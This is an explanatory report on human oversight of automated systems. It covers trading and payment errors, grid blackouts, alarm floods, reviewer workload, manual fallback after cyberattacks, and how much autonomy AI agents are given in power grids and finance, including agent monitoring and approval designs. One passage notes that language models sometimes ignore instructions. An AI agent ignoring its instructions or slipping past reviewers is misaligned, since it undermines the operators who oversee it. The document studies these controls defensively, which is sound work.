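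On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the one total the trader checked read minus 58 million, which looked right. A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every one that could be overridden. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

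Automatic controls did much better, blocking or suspending orders worth about $418 billion, or 94% of the total, without human approval. The desk responsible for watching the orders was covering for absent colleagues and did not escalate 284 alerts. A separate monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the mistake at 9:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, because another screen showed that the bank's exposure to European shares was the opposite of what it should have been. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled, and it lost $48 million.

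A cap on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but its London desk did not. In March 2020, staff had also raised the price move at which the system suspended trading in a share from 5% to 15%, and nobody had reviewed the change since. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the PRA, Britain's other main financial regulator, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

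In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, trace the error to four payments that sanctions screening had blocked. Staff cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system, and the technology team told an employee to enter them on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. A second official checked the entry and also missed the mistake. A third employee spotted a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later.

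Citigroup says that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That is easy to believe of the $81 trillion error, which was more than 500 times the bank's market value, but it is less reassuring about smaller errors, because a large bank can pay $1 billion. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before.

The trader in 2022 found the error by looking at its effect on a risk position, and the third employee in 2024 found the error by looking at its effect on account balances. The people who had approved those transactions were looking at the instruction. An approval screen that showed the bank's resulting balances or positions would therefore help more than another approver looking at the same instruction.

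### Authority without a true picture

Operators who have full authority can fail to use it because nothing seems wrong. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reports that a blackout on 14 August 2003 left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. It began in Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy, whose operators could have ordered customers disconnected to relieve the lines.

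FirstEnergy's alarm system failed at about 2:14 p.m., according to BTW Media, and the operators did not realise it. At 2:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm. Computer staff at FirstEnergy restarted a failed server that afternoon without checking with the control room that the alarms worked. At 3:05 the first major line touched a tree and disconnected. Others followed, and about an hour later the failures spread too fast for anyone to stop.

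One operator was worried about low voltage as early as 1:13 p.m. and asked power plants for support, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. But dispatchers said afterwards that the low voltages were in line with past experience.

Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That would have meant cutting power to many customers on an ordinary summer afternoon. An operator who believed the grid was healthy had no reason to do this and would have struggled to defend the decision later.

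NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects the failed alarm system as an explanation and attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is fair to the managers, who could have arranged for a warning when the alarms stopped working. It is less fair to the operators, who would have had to become suspicious because no alarms were appearing. By contrast, Texas operators could see the frequency falling in the early hours of 15 February 2021, and they ordered power cuts to customers that saved the grid from collapse with less than five minutes to spare.

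### How many alarms a person can handle

A lack of alarms misled FirstEnergy's operators, but control rooms more often have too many. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives the example of a flood that begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

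Many of the industry's benchmarks go back to a guide first published in 1999, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The equipment maker ABB lists two of its targets: less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Another supplier, Emerson, gives typical targets together with the levels at which a plant should take action:

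| Measure for one operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Fewer than 12 | More than 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Less than 1% | More than 5% |
| Alarms marked high priority | About 5% | More than 15% |

A target of 12 alarms an hour leaves an average of five minutes for each. The magazine Chemical Engineering notes that this target comes largely from companies' practical experience, so it is a reasonable starting point and not a measured limit of human attention. A plant can also meet the target on average even if it has 200 alarms in one hour and none in the other 23, since that averages about eight an hour.

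Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes. That is one every 2.3 seconds, more than 25 times the benchmark rate for a major upset. At that rate, acknowledging alarms takes up the time an operator needs to find the cause. Citigroup's 711 warnings had a similar effect, although they all appeared in one box.

Plants can reduce the load on operators by removing alarms that require no action and grouping those with the same cause. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten. It adds that many companies struggle to do this without making operators less aware of what is happening.

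### What workload does to review

The number of harmful actions that review stops is

harmful actions × share that reach a reviewer × share that the reviewer catches

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system proposes 1,000 harmful actions in a year, among a far larger number of harmless ones. If 80% of the harmful actions reach reviewers, who catch 60% of those, the reviewers stop 480. The other 520 go ahead, 200 of them unreviewed and 320 approved by a reviewer. If a heavier workload cuts the catch rate to 20%, reviewers stop only 160, even though the written policy has not changed and 800 harmful actions still reach them.

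| Arrangement | Harmful actions reviewed | Share caught | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with enough time | 800 | 60% | 480 |
| Overloaded reviewer | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| Overloaded reviewer who must see every action | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Reviewer with enough time who sees only the riskiest actions | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| Two reviewers whose errors are independent | 800 | 84% | 672 |
| Two reviewers who mostly make the same errors | 800 | 64% | 512 |

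After an accident, a company may start requiring approval for every action. In this example, that raises the number of harmful actions stopped from 160 to only 200, and only if the extra work does not lower the catch rate further. If the company can tell which actions are risky, sending reviewers fewer actions works much better, even though 300 harmful ones then bypass review.

The last two rows show what a second reviewer adds. If each reviewer independently misses 40%, both miss only 16%. But if they share a misunderstanding, as the three people who handled the Revlon payment did, the second may catch only a tenth of what the first missed, stopping 32 more actions instead of 192.

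### When refusal works

Some refusals have prevented serious harm. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. Each request restarted the 60-day period. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. In late 1961 doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United States.

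Kelsey had the relevant training, a way to gain time and managers who did not punish her for the delay. She also worked under supervision with veto, since the drug would have gone on sale if she had done nothing. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug needed the agency's positive approval. Employees at the New York Fed had similar advantages when they reviewed 30 of the fraudulent Bangladesh Bank instructions, because the money could not move during the review.

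Designers can also make reviewers more careful. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, such as having them decide for themselves first or wait for the advice to appear. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by asking staff which one they prefer may pick a bad one.

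Most proposals that reach a reviewer are harmless, and the rarity of harmful ones is a harder problem to fix. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports counter this by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea for AI, "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend on it too much. Planted errors keep reviewers alert and let the company measure their catch rate instead of assuming it is 60%.

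The strongest evidence for giving reviewers less to do also comes from radiology. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025, AI scored the risk of each mammogram in one group. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. They still decided whether to call each woman back, and they spent more of their time on the images most likely to show a tumour.

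## Can people take over when the automation fails?

People can usually take over part of a service for a short time, especially if the equipment is simple and some staff have run it by hand. Few industrial companies say they could run everything manually for more than two days.

"Taking over" can mean three things. Stopping an automated system ends its control of the equipment. Manual fallback keeps the service running by hand, or with simpler equipment, while the automation is unavailable or not trusted. Restoration gets the automation working so that staff can rely on it again.

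A company may be good at shutting down its system but poor at running it by hand or restarting it. In May 2021 criminals got into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the US east coast. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, told the Senate that staff shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in about 15 minutes. The company then ran one line by hand for a limited period, using fuel already in storage. Restarting the rest took much longer. TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege* reports that the shutdown lasted six days and led to fuel shortages and a state of emergency affecting 17 states.

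### Why stopping is not always safe

A trading halt is a fairly safe way to stop a market because share orders can wait, but some physical processes need control even when they produce nothing. A nuclear reactor that generates 3,000 MW of heat still gives off about 200 MW just after the chain reaction stops, and around 15 MW a day later, so it still needs cooling. If an aluminium smelter loses power for several hours, the metal can solidify in its cells, and restarting them all may take months. When a water company stops its pumps, pressure falls and dirty water can seep into the pipes. Customers may have to boil their water even after the pumps restart.

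Engineers choose a safe position for each piece of equipment. If the power fails, a spring might close a fuel valve but open a cooling water valve. A single button that shut everything on a site would put some equipment in the wrong position.

The ability to stop an automated system also depends on having a manual fallback. If stopping a controller would cut off a town's water, a waterworks manager who suspects it is faulty and has the authority to stop it will probably still leave it running while someone investigates.

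### What the 15% figure measures

The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, published its latest survey of industrial security on 10 November 2026. It asked 696 people whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without a central control system, for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially capable and 40% did not know, which leaves 11% for all other answers. Excluding those who did not know, a quarter said they were fully capable.

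*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the respondents as IT and security professionals. Many of them would not operate the plant by hand themselves, so some of the "don't know" answers may reflect the respondent's job more than the plant's capability. "Partially capable" is also vague. It could describe a factory that can run one of its four production lines indefinitely, or one that can run all four for a day. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) points out that seven security suppliers sponsored the survey. Several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

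The 15% combines industries that differ greatly in how easily people can run them by hand. For water and wastewater, a separate SANS Institute survey found that 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually, while 39% could not or were unsure. In 2023, 56% of respondents to the SANS Institute survey had documented and practised a plan for running their systems in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. These higher figures are compatible with the 15%, because a plant can have a good plan for reduced operation and still be unable to run fully for 48 hours.

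Many outages last much longer than 48 hours. According to Hinton, 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. Muncaster writes that the longest reported shutdown lasted a year.

SANS also surveyed senior security executives, who were more optimistic. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's business IT, though SANS does not say how many answered. 62% expected to manage temporarily on manual controls, and 38% to run indefinitely on isolated control systems. But Hinton notes that the two groups answered different questions. A plant that loses its business network may still have working controllers, so the executives were considering an easier case.

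A week later, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group for companies that sell security for operational technology (OT), cited the 15%, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. The coalition's report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration. The coalition argues that attackers are using AI to target industrial equipment faster than traditional defences can respond, so AI security policy should make the ability to keep operating a central aim. The survey supports this, since few respondents could vouch for their manual fallback, but it does not show that the other 85% of plants would stop.

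### Three recoveries

In the three cases below, attacks or a software mistake forced organisations to operate without their automation, though most of the physical equipment still worked.

| | Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Maersk, June 2017 | Users of CrowdStrike software, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done by hand | Closing circuit breakers at substations | Taking bookings and tracking containers | Writing prescriptions and boarding passes, repairing computers one by one |
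| Return of the service | Three to six hours | Partial service throughout, with delays for days | From hours to more than five days |
| Return of the automation | Still incomplete after ten weeks | Most of it in ten days | About 99% of computers in ten days |
| What helped | Switches on site and staff who had used them | Working ships, phones and one surviving copy of key data | Paper records, phones and staff who could reach the machines |

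On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers themselves. The SANS Institute's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours, and that staff then ran the network without its central control system.

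A US government team later interviewed staff in Ukraine. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) concludes that the companies had no plan for such an event but recovered quickly because they were used to operating by hand. It warns that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation. In March 2016, more than ten weeks after the outage, all three companies were still operating under constraints. Their quick manual recovery is therefore little evidence of how fast they could restore their automation.

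A local distribution network is also one of the easier systems to run by hand. Once someone has closed a breaker, electricity keeps flowing until something changes, so staff can move on to the next substation. A distillation column or a chemical reactor needs constant adjustment, so the same number of people could run far less equipment.

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost most of its computers to the NotPetya malware on 27 June 2017. Its ships could still sail, but office and terminal staff had lost the records of what was in each container and where it was going. They took bookings by phone and through personal messaging accounts, and tracked cargo with spreadsheets and paper. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then Maersk's chairman, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that volume fell by only 20% during the ten days the company spent reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Maersk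 put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk's recovery also depended on luck. According to Wired, the company found only one intact copy of the data that controlled who could log in to its network. That copy survived on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware reached it.

The security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, but the withdrawal did not fix computers that had already crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. People had to restart and repair many of them one at a time, often in person.

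Many family doctors in England lost access to appointments and patient records. The National Health Service told patients that surgeries were using paper records, handwritten prescriptions and their usual phone lines. This was slower, but doctors could still treat the patients in front of them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It had aircraft and crews, but its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes, and each cancelled flight left more people in the wrong city. Staff could write boarding passes by hand, but they could not reschedule thousands of crew members by hand before the new schedule was out of date.

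Delta's chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each reset took ten minutes, the job would take almost 6,700 hours of labor, or about 33 hours for 200 people working nonstop. The number of technicians can therefore limit how fast systems are restored, even when everyone knows the fix.

### How manual capacity disappears

When automation fails, the people who could take over have often already left. Much of the saving from automating a remote pumping station comes from no longer staffing it, so the workers who knew how to run it retire or move to other jobs. Very few of the remaining employees may know how. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk, while 5% reported no such dependence.

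Employees who stay can lose skills through lack of practice. Some of the best measurements come from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true in a control room, an operator who hasn't worked by hand for years may remember how to close a valve but take too long to decide which one. A drill that only tests whether staff can move the valves would not detect this delay.

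Engineers sometimes remove the local controls as well. A handwheel on a valve or a gauge beside a tank needs maintenance, and a company may see little reason to replace it when operators can do the same job from a screen. Once it is gone, even an experienced operator has to rely on the computer. The Ukrainian recovery prompted the US Congress to set up a research programme in 2019 on using analogue equipment and manual controls to protect the most important parts of the energy system.

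Customers may also depend on remote suppliers because they have neither the software nor the knowledge to run the service alone. Hinton reports that if their main automation supplier disappeared, 58% of respondents would shut down or be unable to operate within a year, and only 10% could continue indefinitely. Replacing the supplier would take one to three years for 42% of respondents and three to five years for another 28%.

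In September 2025, check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplies to airports failed. Staff at several European airports checked in passengers by hand, but Brussels Airport still asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures because Collins could not yet deliver a secure version of the software. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to have rapid recovery or manual fallback for critical systems that third parties run.

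### What it costs to keep a fallback

The cost depends mainly on how many places need a person at the same time. Suppose a water company has 60 unstaffed pumping stations and 40 operators (the figures here are invented). Keeping one person at each station around the clock would take 10,080 hours of work a week. If each employee works 35 hours a week, the company would need 288 people, who would cost £14.4 million a year at £50,000 each.

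If a pump can safely run for several hours between visits, one person could cover six stations by driving between them. The company would then need ten people on duty at a time, or 20 a day on 12-hour shifts. Its 40 operators could manage that for some weeks by working alternate days, though their normal work would have to wait. To stay in practice, each might train for two days every three months. That training would take 320 working days a year, about one and a half employees' time, and cost roughly £73,000.

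The cheaper arrangement works only if the stations still have local controls and pumps set by hand stay within safe limits between visits. It would also supply water less efficiently. The company could reduce the work further by deciding in advance which customers need water most and which stations it could leave off.

Some services have no practical manual equivalent. Visa could not hire enough clerks to approve its card payments by phone while shoppers waited, and automatic protection on a power grid acts faster than a person could. Operators of these services can reasonably argue that full manual fallback is unrealistic. They can instead keep a second automated system that runs different software, or plan for a reduced service, such as accepting cash.

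Old equipment is another obstacle. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that operators cannot easily replace many of these systems and sometimes cannot isolate them from the network without causing serious problems. Taking a system offline for a test could interrupt power, water or healthcare. That risk is a reason to test one part of a plant at a time, preferably during planned maintenance, but a company that never tests won't know whether its fallback works.

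Many companies still rely on untested plans. In *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), the previous edition of the SANS survey, 66% of respondents had backup or recovery procedures for their OT, but only 33% tested or simulated recovery. In 2026, 46% of organisations that tested at least once a year and had fully included control systems in their recovery plans expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Companies that test may have more money and better equipment, so testing may not account for the whole difference. These recovery times are also only expectations, and Hinton cites a finding by the data-security company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

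The people who would have to run the plant by hand are often missing from these tests. Security executives told SANS that enterprise IT security staff must attend 83% of their exercises for industrial incidents, while plant managers and frontline operators must attend only 58%. SANS recommends testing with those operators at least once a year.

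## What are AI agents already allowed to do in these sectors?

Companies mostly let AI agents based on language models look up information, run simulations and draft recommendations, while a person makes the decision. Agents have more freedom in payments, where a customer can already let one buy goods within set limits. Public examples of language-model agents operating equipment on power grids or in factories are hard to find. Learned controllers do operate some cooling systems and distillation columns, but each can set only a fixed list of values.

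### Why an agent is harder to limit

An engineer who approves a conventional controller knows what it can do. A tank controller, for example, positions one valve. The learned cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested chose 12 settings every five minutes, so the software could check each one against a written limit.

An agent receives a goal and a set of tools, and works out which tools to use and in what order. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the situation, reasons about it, acts, records the result and starts again until it meets a stopping condition. The agent can put together a series of actions that nobody wrote in advance, and change its approach halfway through. An agent with ten tools that takes six steps has a million possible sequences (10⁶), before counting the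 different instructions it could give each tool.

Limits on single steps can miss problems caused by several steps together. Suppose a grid company lets an agent move any maintenance job by up to a week. Each move might be harmless on its own, but two of them could put both of a town's power lines out of service at the same time. To prevent this, the company would also need a limit on the resulting schedule, and somebody would have to think of it in advance. Al-Refai and colleagues add that errors can build up as the agent's loop repeats, so a small mistake in the second step may affect every later step.

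*Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Santos Xavier and Qiu, 2026) compares two designs for agents that use grid simulation software. The first lets the agent call only functions that a programmer has prepared, which makes it highly reliable, but each new function takes more programming. The second, which the paper proposes, lets the agent write code and use everything the simulation software offers. It relies for safety on checks of the code and on a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the code runs. This is reasonable for simulator studies, where a bad result wastes some computing time, but it would be much harder to justify on a live grid.

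### Advising, preparing and executing

An agent's authority depends on what happens to its output. Suppose a company wants to disconnect a transformer for repairs while a nearby line is out of service.

- An agent that advises tells an engineer about the conflict. The engineer finds a new date and changes the schedule.
- An agent that prepares actions writes the new schedule and waits for the engineer to approve it. This is prior approval.
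- An agent that executes changes the schedule itself, either under standing approval or while someone watches and can stop it.

The engineer has the same formal authority in the first two cases but does different work. To find a new date, the engineer has to look at the other jobs that week and may notice a second problem. Approving a finished schedule takes one click, and a person can easily click without checking, as the approval of Citigroup's mistaken payments shows. A company that moves from agents that give advice to agents that prepare actions may therefore lose some human judgement, even though its written policy still requires human approval.

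### Outage reviews in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. It is one of the few grid operators known to use agents in daily work. Companies that want to take a power plant or line out of service send CAISO a request, and its reviewers check whether the grid can run without it.

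In 2025, CAISO began testing Genie, a system from the grid software company OATI. In a statement published by the American Public Power Association, CAISO's technology chief, Khaled Abdul-Rahman, said the aim was to improve operators' awareness of the grid and free up time for other tasks. OATI trained the system on CAISO's past outages and operating procedures. Operators then tested its four agents one at a time, partly because AI systems can make things up, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

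The fullest description of the finished system comes from its supplier, OATI. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, reports what CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan presented at a 2026 conference. One agent analyses the next day's outage requests every night and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about procedures and past outages, with citations. A third monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. OATI calls a further group "autonomous" because an event can start them without a request, but they too only analyse, monitor and advise.

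These accounts describe no agent that may approve, refuse or reschedule an outage, or send instructions to equipment. Khuhro writes that reviewers keep final authority and see the evidence behind each recommendation. GovTech describes the same arrangement on a smaller scale. If an upcoming outage does not match earlier ones that used the same equipment, Genie can flag the mismatch in a report to operators.

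CAISO wanted help because it receives more than 500 new requests a day for power plants and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes roughly 40 hours of staff time, or about three and a half minutes per request. Genie analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each.

Reviewers can use the time they save to study the difficult requests. But the nightly report influences which requests they regard as difficult, and a dangerous one that Genie fails to flag may get less attention than before. When asked at the conference how to test for such misses, the panel recommended comparing the AI's results with those of older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. People provide that defence only if they still examine some of the requests that Genie did not flag. CAISO could test how well reviewers examine requests by planting some with known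 faults, as airports do with X-ray images. Khuhro's account gives no miss rate for either the agents or the reviewers.

### Research assistants for grid operators and planners

US national laboratories have built several assistants that work on simulated grids. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a system in which one agent schedules power production and another uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and find equipment that could fail. Language models coordinate the agents and explain the results, but conventional engineering software does the calculations. Argonne tested the system with several language models on standard grid models and reports that it consistently produced correct results. Kibaek Kim, one of the researchers, says the system does not replace operators.

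The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's eGridGPT has a similar purpose. According to Gao and colleagues, it suggests decisions and then checks them in simulation. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose combining eGridGPT with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and call human oversight crucial.

Both designs address a known weakness of language models. At the conference Khuhro covers, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that the models sometimes invent categories of grid data or ignore instructions. Anderson's team has its agents call standard software to check for overloaded lines and abnormal voltages, then repeat the checks with the recommended action in place. This can catch an action that would overload a line, but not an error in the model of the grid itself, because that error would affect both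 checks equally.

Gao and colleagues, also at Argonne, built their agent for planners, who decide which power plants and lines a grid needs. More than 2,060 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to American grids at the end of 2025, and a typical project waits about five years. A planner asks the agent a question in ordinary language. The agent gathers data, builds the cases, runs the simulations, proposes solutions and writes a report. The planner then decides what to do.

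| System | Stage | What it can change by itself | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie at CAISO | In daily use | Its own reports, alerts and answers | Whether an outage goes ahead |
| GridMind | Research | Simulated cases | Whether to follow a recommendation |
| eGridGPT | Research | Simulated cases | Whether to follow a suggestion |
| Argonne's planning agent | Demonstration | Study cases, code and draft reports | Which plan to adopt |

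In the older planning process, people did most of the steps between the question and the decision, and could notice a wrong assumption along the way. The agent logs every step, so a planner can still look for wrong assumptions, but a thorough check would take up much of the time the agent saves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the agent fairly against an expert.

Utilities can also acquire AI less deliberately than CAISO did. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025) notes that small utilities often buy products with AI already built in and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. The supplier may then decide what the AI can do. Dairyland Power Cooperative instead built a private AI system, VoltWrite, which it offers to other rural cooperatives. Field inspectors can connect to it through augmented-reality glasses.

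### What Anthropic's figures can and cannot show

Anthropic's February 2026 study of almost a million agent actions covers human supervision of agents more broadly, though mostly outside infrastructure. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper limit because, when its researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The sample therefore probably contains at least 270,000 actions with no human involvement.

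People were involved less often in complex tasks than in simple ones, the opposite of what a cautious policy would produce. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Some of that freedom may have little to do with trust, since Anthropic's coding agent asks for approval of every action until the user changes the setting.

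Agents also pause work without a person interrupting them. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This helps people who have stopped checking each step, but it depends on the model detecting when human input is needed. An escalation trigger in separate software, such as a rule that halts any payment above £1,000, works even when the model detects no problem.

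The sample does not represent infrastructure, because it covers a single provider and no field other than software engineering makes up more than a few percent of the actions. If 1% of the actions had come from power grids, the overall figure of 73% would have changed by at most one percentage point, whether people approved all of those actions or none.

Anthropic notes that software is also unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. An operator cannot test disconnecting a real transmission line in the same way. The sample includes some actions with physical or public consequences, such as moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory and responding to fire emergencies, but Anthropic cannot tell which sampled actions were real and which were simulations or tests.

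Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor an agent and intervene. The evidence on overloaded reviewers supports the argument against approving every action. But monitoring an agent helps only if a person has enough time to intervene, which a programmer usually has and a grid operator often lacks. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer approval steps.

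### How much autonomy British financial firms allow

The Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) found that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to the Chinese business news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网财经, 2026). Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

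About 100 firms completed the whole survey, describing their own practices. If all of them answered the question on autonomy, 2% represents two firms, and the figure would double if two more loosened their rules.

The share of UK financial firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and to 86% in 2026, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). It is harder to tell whether autonomy has also grown. In the 2024 survey, 2% of AI uses had fully autonomous decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. One firm can have hundreds of uses, so comparing this figure with a share of firms does not show that autonomy stayed the same.

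A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The definition of autonomy matters even more here, because a firm whose agent sorts customers' emails without asking for approval could belong to both the 93% that allow autonomy and the 98% that do not allow much of it. Much of the work is similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that four of the industry's five most common uses of AI were in the back office.

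The British survey also found that third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about security. A firm that limits an agent's authority may therefore be unable to check for itself whether the limits work, or whether they still work after the supplier updates the model.

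### What the rules require

Several documents call for human control of AI in infrastructure, but few of them create a legal duty.

| Document | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, 2024 | Operators have "the final input" | No |
| NERC's standard on operator credentials | Certified people fill real-time control positions | Yes, for companies that run the main North American grids |
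| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), December 2025 | Limits on active control by AI without a human in the loop | No |
| Joint guidance on AI agents, May 2026 | Human approval of high-impact actions | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | People can understand, override and stop high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 |

NERC's phrase "the final input" best fits prior approval, where an operator approves each action before it happens. But a company could argue that an operator with a veto also has the final input, even if the operator rarely uses it. NERC's binding standard requires trained people in the control room, so a company cannot hand a control position to an agent, but it does not require those people to approve each action. Automatic generation control already sends its signals without their approval. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI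 in the American electricity sector and expected adoption to outpace new rules. They suggest matching controls to the consequences, so that automatic protection would have a manual fallback and AI would have more freedom with customers' energy reports.

The December 2025 guidance, from CISA and eight other agencies, separates AI that recommends actions from AI that directly influences control. Recommendations can go through a plant's existing procedures for approving changes. The agencies warn that with direct control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, and to log the AI's actions under its own identity. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT. The advice to "limit" direct control still leaves room for learned controllers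 like those at chemical plants, particularly where separate protective systems remain in place.

Six agencies from five countries issued the May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its scope includes strict limits on what agents can access, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's summary, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*. A company that follows the advice on human approval must decide which actions count as high-impact, which gives standing approval to all the others. Moving one maintenance job might reasonably count as low-impact, but moving 50 in a night would not, so the company must also consider how many low-impact actions an agent may take.

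The EU AI Act is the only one of these documents that will impose a legal duty of human oversight specifically for AI. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed.

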